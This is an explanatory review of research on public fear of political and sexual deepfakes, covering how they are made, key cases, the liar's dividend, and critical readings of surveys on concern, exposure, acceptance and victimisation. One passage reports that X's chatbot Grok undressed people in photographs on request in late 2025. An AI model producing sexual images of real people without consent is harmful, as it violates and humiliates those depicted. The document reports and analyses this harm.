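# Public fear of political deepfakes and sexual deepfakes, and how it shapes responses to synthetic media

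## What deepfakes are and why people fear them

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), in which a real person appears to say or do something they never said or did. The name combines "deep learning", the kind of machine learning behind the technique, and "fake". Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, which includes any image, recording or video made or altered with AI, whether or not it deceives anyone. Synthetic media also includes a digital voice for a patient who has lost their own to disease, and film footage altered to make an actor look twenty years younger. The newest kind is generative video, which AI systems make from a text description, a picture or an existing clip.

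Misleading video does not require AI. An editor can slow a politician's speech until she sounds drunk, or present footage of one riot as footage of another. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society, Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheap fakes" (now usually written "cheapfakes") for these older techniques. Part of their argument was that successful deception had never required advanced software and that deepfakes were not a new threat to democracy.

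Researchers define deepfakes differently, and this affects what their findings mean. Paris and Donovan count only video altered through machine learning. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019), an influential legal article, uses the word for all "hyper-realistic digital falsification of images, video, and audio". Denia and Durant (2025), in *Does "distance lend enchantment"?*, gave members of the public a plainer definition, "digitally manipulated videos that show people saying or doing things they never really did", which would also cover a speech re-cut by hand. Two people who say they worry about deepfakes may therefore be worrying about different things.

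### How people make them

Face swapping, the original technique, needs pictures of both the person whose face the maker wants to use and the person already in the video. A program trains on both sets. One part of it, the encoder, reduces each picture to a compact description of expression, angle and lighting. Another part, the decoder, rebuilds a face from that description. The swap works because the two people share one encoder but each has a separate decoder. The maker runs each frame of the existing video through the encoder, then uses the decoder for the new face to rebuild it with the original expression.

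In 2018, making a deepfake took a fair amount of material and some patience. Chesney and Citron describe a New York Times reporter who used 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to put his own face on Pratt, with a result they call semi-realistic. He needed help from someone experienced in blending faces into footage to make a realistic video of himself as the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel. But they also cite a man who made what he considered a "pretty good" video of a girl from his high school with around 380 photos from her Instagram and Facebook accounts, and plenty of people who are not famous have that many photos online.

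Making a deepfake now requires even less. "Nudify" apps take one ordinary photograph and replace the clothes with an invented naked body. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) asked makers of such images in Australia about their tools. One said he had "literally Googled it", found a website and put the picture in.

Voice cloning software uses recordings of a person to speak typed words in that person's voice. In the older method, engineers cut speech into fragments about half a syllable long and reassemble them into new words, which takes many clean recordings. Apple recorded 10 to 20 hours of speech to build its assistant Siri, according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018). Newer systems learn the general characteristics of a voice from many speakers, and then need only a short sample of the person they imitate. The same explainer cited reports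 of clones made from a few seconds of speech.

Text-to-video users don't need to supply any video, because the developer has already trained a model on an enormous amount of footage. The user describes a scene in a sentence or two, and may add a photograph to specify someone's appearance. Most of the resulting videos are not deepfakes, because they don't show a real person. A video becomes a deepfake when the user asks for a real person, and the main obstacle to that is the company's limits on what its system will generate.

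### From a Reddit account to public tools

The first deepfakes were sexual. In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting clips with the faces of female celebrities on the bodies of pornographic performers, and the technique took its name from the account. VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created as a Way to Own Women's Bodies* reports that the first in-depth news article appeared that December, and that by mid-January 2018 a user-friendly program, FakeApp, let people run the algorithm who could not have written it themselves. A Reddit forum for such videos drew more than 100,000 users before it closed.

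A few months later, in April 2018, the news site BuzzFeed and the actor and director Jordan Peele released a political deepfake as a warning. In the short video, Barack Obama seems to caution viewers about fake news and says things a former president would be unlikely to say on camera, including an obscenity about Donald Trump. Euronews' *Obama appears in fake news awareness video* (2018) describes how the screen then splits to show Peele impersonating Obama. By September the video had more than 4.8 million views.

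It was less automatic than its fame suggests. The voice was Peele's own. A BuzzFeed producer pasted Peele's mouth over Obama's in ordinary editing software, replaced the jawline with one that moved to match, and then left FakeApp to smooth the result for more than 56 hours. (Fortune gives the 56 hours as the length of the sample recordings, which looks like a slip and makes the method seem hungrier for source material than it was.)

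The press amplified the warning. Fortune's headline called the ease of faking video "so scary", and the article described hypothetical fake videos of soldiers committing war crimes and a presidential candidate molesting children. That December, *Seeing but not believing*, a report for ABC News by Kingston, Phillips and Yang (2018), opened with the Obama video and referred to "potentially damaging doppelgangers". Denia and Durant quote a commentator who later recalled that The New York Times, the BBC "and just about everyone else sounded the alarm". Much of this alarm was about political deepfakes, though the best-known one of 2018 was a public service announcement that revealed it was fake before the end. Sexual deepfakes made without their subjects' consent were already circulating.

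Since then the tools have moved from hobbyists' forums to search engines, app subscriptions and chatbots. Flynn and colleagues describe free and paid nudify apps, and sites that make custom sexual images from a description of the woman. In late 2025 users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request.

### Two fears that work differently

A political deepfake can do harm by being believed. Chesney and Citron were especially concerned about fakes released early enough to spread before an election but too late for the candidate to rebut them. Voters cannot recast their ballots, so a later correction would not undo the harm. They thought a well-executed fake of this kind was bound to tip an election eventually.

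Chesney and Citron were forecasting when they wrote this. Most of the real political incidents they could cite were cruder forgeries. One was a photograph of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, doctored to show her tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Many people believed the fake even though the original was easy to find and journalists quickly debunked it. Another was the Russian operation against Emmanuel Macron in the 2017 French election, which mixed altered documents into stolen ones. It failed, partly because Macron's team and the press had time to point out the flaws. Neither case settles much about deepfakes, but the González photograph suggests that some people will believe even a poor fake, and the Macron operation suggests that timing matters about as much as Chesney and Citron say.

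Political deepfakes can also do damage without fooling anyone, because their existence makes genuine footage easier to deny. Chesney and Citron named this the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by falsely calling real evidence fake. Suppose a genuine recording shows an official taking a bribe. The official can call it a deepfake without using any software, and if the public has spent several years hearing that anyone can fabricate video, some people who want to believe the official will have a respectable reason to. The denial would be less plausible if the public thought video was very hard to fabricate.

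Their article concludes that the dividend grows, "perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers". If that is right, Peele's video, the alarmed explainers and every well-meant media literacy campaign reduce trust in real recordings. Fortune's explainer raised the same worry in 2018. The argument is plausible but was untested at the time, and political scientists have since tested it in experiments.

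Sexual deepfakes depend less on belief, and can do much of their harm even when viewers know they are fake. Chesney and Citron write that such a video forces a person into "virtual sex" and can leave them humiliated and afraid, whatever its maker intended. Colleagues who know an image is fabricated have still seen it, and the person in it knows they have. Belief can make the harm worse. An employer may find the image in a search and not ask whether it is real, and a blackmailer has more leverage if the victim expects friends to be fooled. One woman told Flynn and colleagues that a friend had threatened to make naked pictures of her and claim that she had sent them to him.

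Flynn and colleagues note that lawmakers in England and Wales for a time left sexual deepfakes out of the law on intimate images because the images were fake. Some of the deepfake makers they interviewed reasoned similarly, and one said that an image does no harm when it is "clearly done as a joke".

Because of this difference, a remedy designed for one fear may do very little about the other. A clear "AI-generated" label removes much of the danger of a deceptive political fake, but it hardly helps the person shown in a sexual deepfake.

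### Why many researchers avoid "revenge pornography"

Sexual deepfakes are one form of what two British law professors, McGlynn and Rackley, define in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2017) as the "non-consensual creation and/or distribution of private sexual images". They expressly count digital manipulation as creation, so the concept could cover deepfakes before the word existed. It now usually includes threats to share such images as well. Much of this abuse is commonly called "revenge porn", but McGlynn and Rackley object to both "revenge" and "porn".

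The "revenge" in "revenge porn" describes one scenario, in which a man posts pictures of a woman after she leaves him, and it draws attention to his motive rather than to what happened to her. People also share such images for money, for a laugh, to gain status among friends, or to control someone. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI) adds that the word implies the victim did something to provoke it. McGlynn and Rackley think "porn" makes images nobody agreed to seem chosen and legitimate. Some legislatures, at first including the one for England and Wales, took "porn" literally and assumed the law could apply only if the image was pornographic or the person sharing it sought sexual gratification.

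A person can make a sexual deepfake without having been close enough to the victim to have a private picture of them. Flynn and colleagues interviewed 10 people who had made and shared sexual deepfakes and 15 who had been targeted, and found four motives: money, curiosity about the technology, a wish to cause harm, and approval from peers. Revenge appeared only where a relationship had ended or someone had turned down an advance. One man had made sexual images of his male friends for stag parties. Four victims had faced demands for money after meeting someone online. Strangers and friends were involved more often, and former partners less often, than in earlier research on real images.

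That last comparison rests on only 25 participants from a recruitment company's database, and the researchers warn that this way of recruiting may explain the shortage of former partners. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a 2025 scoping review, describes research on why people make and view these images as still in its infancy. It is fair to say "often not a former partner, and often not for revenge," but nobody can give good percentages yet.

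The old term "revenge porn" survives because people recognise it. McGlynn and Rackley admit to having used it for that reason. In *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse* (2026), the UK's National Police Chiefs' Council prefers "intimate image abuse", which it uses to cover fake images too, but still mentions that some people call it "revenge porn". Britain's main support line is still called the Revenge Porn Helpline. It received nearly 25,000 reports in 2025, for real and fake images together, according to SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025*.

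### What the evidence has to answer

Some people fear deepfakes because they worry about how others will respond to them. Third-person perception is the belief that other people are more easily misled than oneself. Denia and Durant found something like it in 2023, when they gathered 14 visitors to the MIT Museum for an hour-long conversation about deepfakes. The visitors dwelt on how little other people understood AI and how badly they would cope with it. One conversation among museum-goers cannot establish how common this attitude is. Still, the attitude makes polls harder to interpret, because a person who calls deepfakes a serious danger may mean a danger to others.

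How common is each fear, and who holds it? Does each fear match what deepfakes have done so far? Does the fear itself change what people believe when they see real video, which uses of generative video they will accept, and what laws they demand?

No single method covers all of this. Researchers can use surveys to estimate how many people are worried or say they have been targeted, but not whether the worry is justified. Experiments isolate the effect of a fake by showing it to some people, chosen at random, and not to others, though usually over a short time and in artificial conditions. Records from platforms and elections show what circulated in public, but they will rarely include a sexual deepfake sent round a private WhatsApp group, a common route among the people Flynn and colleagues interviewed. Through interviews and focus groups, researchers can learn why people make deepfakes,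 what it is like to be the target and how people reason about the technology, but not how many others would answer the same way.

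## Surveys on fabricated political statements

Between 42% and 87% of people are worried about political deepfakes or AI misinformation in elections, depending on the survey. Much of that variation comes from how pollsters ask the question. The number of people who have come across a political deepfake is even harder to establish.

### How many people worry

The lowest figure is also the most recent British one. Cooke (2026) reported in The Independent that 42% of respondents were worried about fake videos or deepfakes of candidates and MPs affecting the local and devolved elections of 7 May 2026, 23% were not, and about a third took neither side. The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,005 UK adults online between 30 April and 6 May for the think tank Demos, which wanted to know what AI-generated political content people had come across before the elections. Opinium's *AI, elections and online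 misinformation* describes how it weighted the answers to represent the population nationally and politically.

Worry appeared twice as common in a survey from two years earlier. In *Behind the Deepfake*, Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,403 UK adults for the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI, about a month before a general election. They found that 87.4% were very or somewhat concerned about deepfakes affecting election results or manipulating the political process.

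I doubt anyone should conclude that the fear halved.

The Turing respondents had four options (not at all, not very, somewhat and very concerned) with no midpoint, so people who were only slightly uneasy probably chose "somewhat". They also rated elections alongside seven other possible consequences of deepfakes, including child sexual abuse material and support for terrorism, which may have made them more worried. And a general election has higher stakes than a council election.

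American figures vary for similar reasons. In *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) found that 83.4% of 1,000 adults surveyed in August 2023 had some concern about AI misinformation in the 2024 presidential campaign, with 44.6% very concerned and 38.8% somewhat concerned. Pew Research Center (2024) counted only people who were "extremely" or "very" concerned about fake AI information on the candidates, and found 57%, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats.

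Other pollsters asked people how they expected AI-made content to affect elections. In *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (2024), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 70% thought it likely that AI-made fake information, video or audio would affect the outcome of the presidential election. In Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026), 85% thought AI-made political content was likely to spread misleading information about that year's elections. Respondents could answer "likely" to the Marist question without being especially worried, since they only had to expect some misleading content to circulate.

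| Survey | Fieldwork and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 15–29 August 2023, 1,000 US adults | Concern that AI could spread misinformation during the presidential election | 83.4% somewhat or very concerned |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | 19–21 April 2024, 1,020 US adults | Whether AI-made fake information, video or audio would affect the outcome | 70% very or somewhat likely |
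| Sippy and colleagues | 31 May–5 June 2024, 1,403 UK adults | Concern about deepfakes affecting election results or the political process | 87.4% somewhat or very concerned |
| Marist Poll | 2–4 March 2026, 1,591 US adults | Whether AI-made political content would spread misleading information about the elections | 85% likely or very likely |
| Opinium, for Demos | 30 April–6 May 2026, 2,005 UK adults | Worry about fake videos or deepfakes affecting the May elections | 42% worried, 23% not |

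Everyone in these surveys had just heard a pollster describe the threat, so some may have voiced a worry they would never have raised themselves. In March 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were that AI bots, rather than real people, were answering the surveys that inform government policy and business decisions. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* reports that 80% were very or somewhat concerned, though few had probably thought much about the problem before. If 80% express concern about an obscure problem, then 83% or 87% expressing concern about AI in elections may not mean that people worry about it day to day.

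Asking people to choose between threats is a stricter test of how much they fear deepfakes. PBS News' *Americans are increasingly worried about voting, new poll shows* reports that 26% of Americans picked misleading information as the biggest threat to safe and accurate elections, while a third picked voter fraud. Deepfakes can account for only part of that 26%, since most kinds of misleading information don't require AI. Local Government Lawyer reported that 47% of respondents in the Demos poll were worried about chatbots giving inaccurate information about elections and candidates, slightly more than the 42% who were worried about deepfakes.

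### How many people say they have seen one

The Demos poll asked about deepfakes and any other AI-made pictures, recordings or videos concerning a candidate or politician. Of the respondents, 30% remembered coming across at least one online before the elections, and 16% said they had seen more than five. Another 39% were unsure whether they had seen any.

The wording is broad enough to include a cartoonish AI image of a party leader on a sinking ship, or an AI-illustrated advertisement from the leader's own party, neither of which is likely to deceive anyone. It also includes deepfakes of people who were not standing for election in Britain. Respondents named Donald Trump most often (45%), ahead of Keir Starmer (36%) and Nigel Farage (27%). Those percentages presumably refer to the people who had seen a deepfake, since only 30% of the whole sample had. Cooke also reported that 56% of those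 who had seen one thought it portrayed its subject negatively, which is usually true of satire as well.

Respondents also under-report deepfakes, because they cannot report one that they took for real footage, and they are most likely to miss the best fakes. On the other hand, they may have counted genuine but surprising footage as fake. The true figure could therefore be well above or below 30%, and the 39% who were unsure probably gave the most accurate answer they could.

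American voters reported even more exposure. MacKenzie's *Fifty-five percent of voters say they've seen AI misinformation this election* describes a Morning Consult survey of 2,001 registered voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In mid-October 2024, 55% said they had come across AI-generated fake information during the presidential campaign.

Two years later, Scripps News and Talker Research polled voters about AI political advertisements in the midterm campaign. Rafferty (2026), in *Scripps News poll*, first reported on the morning of 14 October that 40% of voters said AI ads had fooled them. A little over an hour later, the Scripps station KXXV in Texas updated its version of the story, which has 43% in the headline but still has the old number in its web address. The 43% figure appears to be the corrected one.

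Neither number measures deception well. People can report that an ad fooled them only if they later found out, so both exclude everyone who still believes what they saw. The numbers may also include people who were only briefly confused, since Rafferty's summary of the poll describes voters as "confused or even fooled".

Sippy and colleagues first asked a general question, and 34.1% of respondents said they had personally encountered deepfakes of politicians. To check people's memories, they then listed six political deepfakes that had circulated in Britain and five they had made up, which no one could have seen. The ones that had circulated included audio of Keir Starmer swearing at his staff and an image of Rishi Sunak pouring a bad pint. The invented ones included audio of Liz Truss claiming to have had an affair with Boris Johnson.

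On average, 9.1% of respondents recalled each real deepfake and 3.5% recalled each invented one. The researchers estimated true recall at 5.7%, the difference between the unrounded averages. If people falsely recall real deepfakes about as often as invented ones, more than a third of the reported sightings of real deepfakes were errors.

The 5.7% is an average per deepfake, so the share of people who had seen at least one of the six could be much higher. But the subtraction does not remove people who had only heard about a deepfake on the news, because journalists had covered several of the real deepfakes and none of the invented ones. The test is still a reason to be careful with general questions like the one in the Demos poll, which have no such check.

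### Whether the worry is growing

Surveys of concern about political deepfakes can't reliably be compared to show a trend when they used different questions and recruited people differently. Sippy and colleagues compared their 87% with a 2023 survey for the foundation Luminate, in which over 70% of people in the UK were worried about deepfakes and upcoming elections, and suggested that concern might be growing. The same kind of comparison with the Demos poll would suggest that concern had fallen sharply by 2026.

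Measuring a trend requires repeating a question, and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) comes close to doing so. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 1,019 US adults in the summer of 2024 and 1,036 in the summer of 2026, with the 2026 respondents drawn from a panel that it recruits by random sampling. The share who found it easy to know whether what candidates were saying was true fell from 36% in 2024 to 25% in 2026. With samples of this size, an 11-point fall is too large to put down to chance.

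Other answers in the same survey make it doubtful that deepfakes explain this change. The share who found it easy to learn how to register to vote fell from 71% to 63%, and the share who found it easy to learn how to cast a ballot fell from 63% to 54%. Fake videos of politicians are unlikely to explain either drop. The share who found it easy to know whether information in general was true barely moved, from 36% to 37%. Election information in particular seems to have felt harder to handle, and the change from a presidential year to a midterm year may be part of the reason.

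AP-NORC also asked whether people felt more excited or more concerned about AI's future effect on how they get information. The share who were more concerned went from 52% to 47% over two years, a change small enough to be sampling error. The question covers AI tools generally, so the answers might not reflect a change in feelings about deepfakes. But they show no sign of growing alarm, even though the tools for making fakes improved a lot in that time.

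### Confidence in oneself and in other voters

The Elon University survey is the most useful one on third-person perception because it asked people about themselves and then about others in the same words. It found that 38% were confident that they could detect altered or faked video, but only 15% were confident that most voters could. The gap was similar for photos (42% and 15%) and audio (34% and 13%). Men and people under 35 were more confident in their own ability than women and older people were.

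Respondents seem to overrate their own ability to detect fake video, but these numbers don't prove it. If 38% of people really can detect it, then most voters cannot, and respondents who doubt that most voters can are right.

In the same survey, 61% of respondents were confident that they would get accurate and trustworthy news during the election, but only 28% were confident that most voters would. If the 61% were right about themselves, most voters would be getting accurate news, so many people either overrated their own sources or underrated everyone else's.

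The Turing survey shows a similar pattern. Although 92.1% were concerned about deepfakes increasing distrust in information, about 70% still trusted online audio and video at least somewhat. Sippy and colleagues think people may answer differently about society than about their own habits. That fits the MIT Museum visitors who talked mostly about how badly other people would cope.

### Where the fear comes from

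Many Americans were worried about political deepfakes before they could have had much experience of them. NewsNation's *Most adults think AI will add to election misinformation in 2024* reported that majority view before the election. Yan and colleagues also conducted their survey months before the best-known American case of the campaign, the January 2024 phone calls in New Hampshire that imitated Joe Biden's voice. They examined whether concern was associated with using AI tools or following news about AI, and expected people who had used the tools to be less afraid.

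Their method was logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds that a person is concerned while holding the other factors constant. They put everyone who was somewhat or very concerned in one group, and everyone who was unconcerned or unsure in the other. They began with age, education and whether the person worked in science or technology, and then added two measures of familiarity with AI. One was whether the person could name the latest version of ChatGPT (21% could), and the other was whether they had used any generative AI tool (34% had). Next came the frequency of AI news, on a seven-step scale from "never" to "several times an hour". With p as the probability of being concerned, that model is:

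log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1(age) + b2(education) + b3(science or technology job) + b4(knows latest ChatGPT) + b5(has used AI tools) + b6(frequency of AI news)

Using AI tools had no detectable relationship with concern (odds ratio 1.04, where 1 means no relationship; 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.28). The odds of concern were 1.28 times as high with each step up the news scale (interval 1.13 to 1.46).

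The effect is modest. In the whole sample, the odds of concern were about five to one, or a probability of 83%. One step up the scale multiplies the odds by 1.28, which raises the probability to about 87%, and three steps down lowers it to about 70%. News habits therefore help explain who is worried, but most people who rarely see AI news would still be worried.

In a final model, the researchers replaced how often people followed the news with seven news sources. Only television had a statistically significant relationship with concern (odds ratio 1.47), mainly among people aged 65 and over. The researchers emphasize this result, perhaps too much. The estimate for print was almost as large, at about 1.43, but less certain, and with seven sources tested at once, there is a fair chance that one will look significant by accident.

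The result for knowledge is also uncertain. People who could name the latest version of ChatGPT had about a third lower odds of concern, but the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.40 to 1.05, so the survey may have been too small to confirm a real difference. A single survey cannot show that news causes worry either, because people who are already worried about AI may seek out more news about it.

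Yan and colleagues suspect that sensational coverage is partly responsible, but they did not analyse any coverage. In *Politics and Porn* (2020), Gosse and Burkell studied news articles about deepfakes and found that journalists presented four problems: deepfakes were too easy to make and distribute, created false beliefs, undermined the political process, and put people in sexual content without consent. Only the last is mainly about harm to the person in the video.

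Coverage of the Demos poll shows how alarm can build when self-reports are treated as measurements of exposure. In the poll, 30% of respondents said they remembered seeing something AI-generated about a politician, and 39% were not sure. Cooke's article turned the 30% into 16.5 million adults who "saw political deepfakes", under a warning from Demos of a "democratic emergency". Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) said that 16.5 million adults "were exposed to" them. Demos encouraged this reading. Lepper (2026), in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, quotes its claim that deepfakes were "already flooding people's social media feeds". Fact-checkers covering the same elections gave a calmer account. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) reports that the organisation's biggest investigation of the campaign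 was about misleading charts in party leaflets.

In 2026, some American coverage of political deepfakes was alarming and some was reassuring. In September, Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) described a realistic advertisement by Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton that used an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, won. After the election, NPR published Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). If news coverage drives worry about political deepfakes, surveys taken after more stories like Javaid's should find less of it.

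## Surveys and interviews on sexual deepfakes

People often find out when someone has put their face on a naked body, but hardly anyone can tell from experience whether a political deepfake has swung an election. Researchers who study sexual deepfakes can therefore ask respondents what has happened to them and what they have done to others, as well as what worries them. Most people say sexual deepfakes are wrong and harmful, but most also rate them below phone theft. Estimates of the share of adults who have been targeted range from about 2% to over 14%.

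### Worry and acceptance in England and Wales

In April 2025 the consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports that six in ten were very or somewhat worried about someone making a deepfake of them, and that women were worried more often than men. That figure is for deepfakes in general, so some people may have been thinking of a cloned voice in a phone scam.

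Far fewer respondents, 7% or about 120 people, had appeared in a sexual or intimate deepfake, according to Paul, who covered the survey for the radio station LBC. Of those, 51% said they had gone to the police. That is surprisingly high, because only 4% of the people who contact the Revenge Porn Helpline also report to the police. People may call a helpline because they want to avoid the police, but in such a small group, 20 careless answers could also shift the 51% by up to 17 points.

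About a quarter of respondents accepted, or felt neutral about, viewing, making, sharing or selling sexual deepfakes without consent, a result that made headlines. Turner's headline, *One in Four See No Issue with Sexual Deepfakes, Police Survey Finds*, counts neutral answers as approval. About 13% saw nothing wrong with making and sharing the images, and another 12% were neutral. Some of the neutral group may not care, while others may not have understood the question or may have preferred not to think about it.

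One of the survey's scenarios, which is hard to misunderstand, describes someone who makes an intimate deepfake of their partner, tells the partner about it and, after an argument, shares it with other people. Turner reports that 13% thought this should be both legally and morally acceptable, and 9% were neutral.

Desroches and colleagues found that 92% of respondents agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful. If about 25% accepted them or were neutral, at least 17% did so while agreeing that they cause harm (25 + 92 − 100 = 17). A campaign that only explains the harm would tell those people something they already believe.

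Few respondents admitted to making sexual deepfakes. Turner reports that 5% had made a deepfake of any kind. Of those, 34% (about 29 people) had made a sexual one of someone they knew, and 14% (about 12 people) had made one of someone they didn't know. Makers therefore seem to be much rarer than targets, which could be because some makers target many people and others won't admit it in a survey. Turner mentions one creator who posted more than 1,800 videos. Desroches and colleagues also suspect that a small group may do much of the making and viewing, and want more research on it.

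The police publicity called the survey nationally representative, but Crest Advisory told the regulator Ofcom that, because of the study's design, it would not be appropriate to generalise the results to the wider population. The sample matched the population on gender, age, ethnicity and region, but the young men in it, for example, could still be unusual in other ways.

### What acceptance goes with

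Respondents who found it acceptable to make, view, share and sell sexual deepfakes were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography, to hold misogynistic views and to feel positive about AI. Pornography or misogyny might cause this acceptance, but the survey cannot establish that either does.

The traits overlap, which makes it hard to tell which of them influence acceptance. Imagine 100 young men, 60 of whom watch pornography, and 100 older women, 10 of whom do. Suppose that 30% of the men and 10% of the women accept sexual deepfakes, and that watching pornography makes no difference in either group. Then 19 of the 70 people who watch pornography would accept them (27%), compared with 21 of the 130 who don't (16%). Pornography would seem to increase acceptance, even though the whole difference came from age and gender.

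It is also unclear which came first, the traits or the attitudes, because Crest asked about everything at once. A man who already thinks of women as objects may watch more pornography because of it, and someone who has enjoyed using a nudify app may feel better about AI afterwards. Proto Thema's *The normalization of digital sexism* (2025) notes that the researchers wanted further study of how age and gender relate to these attitudes. For now, the traits could help the police decide whom a campaign should reach, but they're a poor guide to what would change people's minds.

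### Making, sharing and viewing

The largest survey on the subject is from 2023, when the polling company YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in the United States, Mexico, Australia, South Korea and six European countries. Respondents rated whether various acts should be crimes, on a scale from −2 ("definitely should not") to 2 ("definitely should"). The average was above zero for every act, even watching a sexual deepfake (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*).

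Respondents rated sharing a sexual deepfake of an ordinary person 0.68 points worse than watching one. They rated paying someone to make one 0.33 points worse than making it oneself, and the researchers suggest this may be because going to that trouble looks malicious. Whether the person depicted was famous made little difference, only 0.03 points in the ratings for watching.

They were also more lenient about fake images than real ones, especially when nobody had shared them. They rated secretly filming or photographing someone 0.56 points worse than making a deepfake of them, but posting a real image only 0.27 points worse than posting a fake one. The first gap may be larger partly because secretly filming someone involves spying on them in person. But the ratings also fit the idea that an image being fake is less of an excuse once other people can see it.

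Women judged all the deepfake behaviours more severely than men did. The difference was 0.57 points for watching a deepfake of an ordinary person, almost as large as the difference between sharing and watching.

Across the ten countries, 28.1% of respondents knew at least a little about "deepfake pornography", as the questionnaire called it, and in France and Mexico more than half had never heard of it. The survey described it in two sentences before asking for opinions. Many of the answers were therefore first reactions, and may have changed as the images became more familiar.

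*Violation of my body* (2024), an American survey by Brigham and colleagues, found the same pattern when it asked 315 people about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves, made without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed anyone making such content and opposed sharing it even more, particularly if it was sexual, but some found seeking it out more acceptable. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, the study gives no victimisation rate. Flynn and colleagues discuss one explanation for the leniency towards seeking out such content, that viewers are anonymous and far removed from the person in the image, so the harm is harder for them to appreciate.

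Reported behavior follows the same order. In the ten-country survey, 6.2% had watched a sexual deepfake of a celebrity and 2.9% had watched one of an ordinary person, but only 0.6% had made one of an ordinary person. Men were 3.5 times as likely as women to have watched one of a celebrity. These percentages are probably underestimates, because Umbach and colleagues asked only people who already knew something about deepfake pornography. Two years later, 21% of Crest's respondents had seen a sexual deepfake of a stranger and 14% had seen one of someone they knew. People can see an image without looking for it, though, if a friend sends it or it appears in a feed.

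### How many people have been targets

Umbach and colleagues found that 2.2% of adults had been victims of deepfake pornography. That includes people who said someone had made such pornography of them (1.2%), shared it (1.3%) or threatened to share it (1.2%). Some reported more than one of these. The rate was highest in Australia, at 3.7%.

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports much higher figures from the same respondents. In this paper, 8.0% said someone had digitally altered their face or body to show them nude or in a sexual way. Adding secret filming, stolen images, threats and the sharing of real images brings the total to 22.6%.

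The difference between 8.0% and 2.2% comes from the follow-up questions. People who reported an altered image were then asked whether it was a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. That is reasonable for a question about videos, but the 2.2% excludes people whose faces were put on naked photographs, including the still pictures that nudify apps produce. The figure also depends on victims knowing how the video was made.

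Other studies widen the range of estimates. Flynn and colleagues cite a survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, in which over 14% reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share an altered sexual image of them. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of young people, one by the child-safety organisation Thorn and one by a researcher named Steel.

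| Study | Who answered | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults in 10 countries, 2023 | Someone made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake video | 2.2% |
| Umbach, Henry and Beard | The same adults | Someone made an altered nude or sexual image, by any method | 8.0% |
| Umbach, Henry and Beard | The same adults | Any of five forms of image-based sexual abuse, real or fake | 22.6% |
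| Crest survey | 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, 2025 | Appearing in a sexual or intimate deepfake | 7% |
| Survey in Australia, New Zealand and the UK | 6,109 people | Someone made, shared or threatened to share an altered sexual image | Over 14% |
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13–20 in the US | Sexual deepfake victimisation | 6% |
| Steel | People aged 13–17 | Someone used AI to make sexual images of them | 36.3% |

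Differences in definition explain much of the variation in these rates, but not all of it. Respondents' ages also matter. In the ten-country survey, about a third of adults under 35 reported some form of image-based sexual abuse, compared with under 14% of those aged 50 and over, so a survey with more young people will find more victims. But Thorn and Steel both surveyed young people, and Steel's rate is six times as high, so it would be unwise to quote either figure as the rate for teenagers.

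Rare experiences are also easy to overcount. If one in every 100 people who had never been a target ticked "yes" by mistake, they would account for almost half of a 2.2% victimisation rate. Surveys can miss victims too, because people can't report images they don't know about. Umbach and colleagues think this is especially likely for sexual deepfakes, which people may make for private gratification or share in closed groups. A Danish woman in their survey said it was hard not to wonder whether she was already a victim.

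In the ten-country survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said someone had made deepfake pornography of them, and 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women reported altered sexual images of any kind. Yet nearly all the people in the sexual deepfakes that researchers find online are women. Umbach and colleagues point out that blackmailers often target men and may never publish the images, and that many of the online videos show actresses and musicians, who are seldom in survey panels. Secrecy may also help explain the difference, because a man who is being blackmailed knows that the image exists, while a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake may not know about it.

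The table's surveys of adults also all predate the late-2025 wave of requests for Grok to undress people on X, which *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) measured.

### What victims describe

Surveys reveal little about what it is like to be a target. The most detailed source on this experience is a set of 25 interviews that Flynn and colleagues conducted in Australia in June 2024 with 15 victims (11 women and four men) and 10 perpetrators (eight men and two women). Their 2025 paper is mainly about motives and their 2026 paper is mainly about harm. Both draw on the same interviews, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. All names below are pseudonyms.

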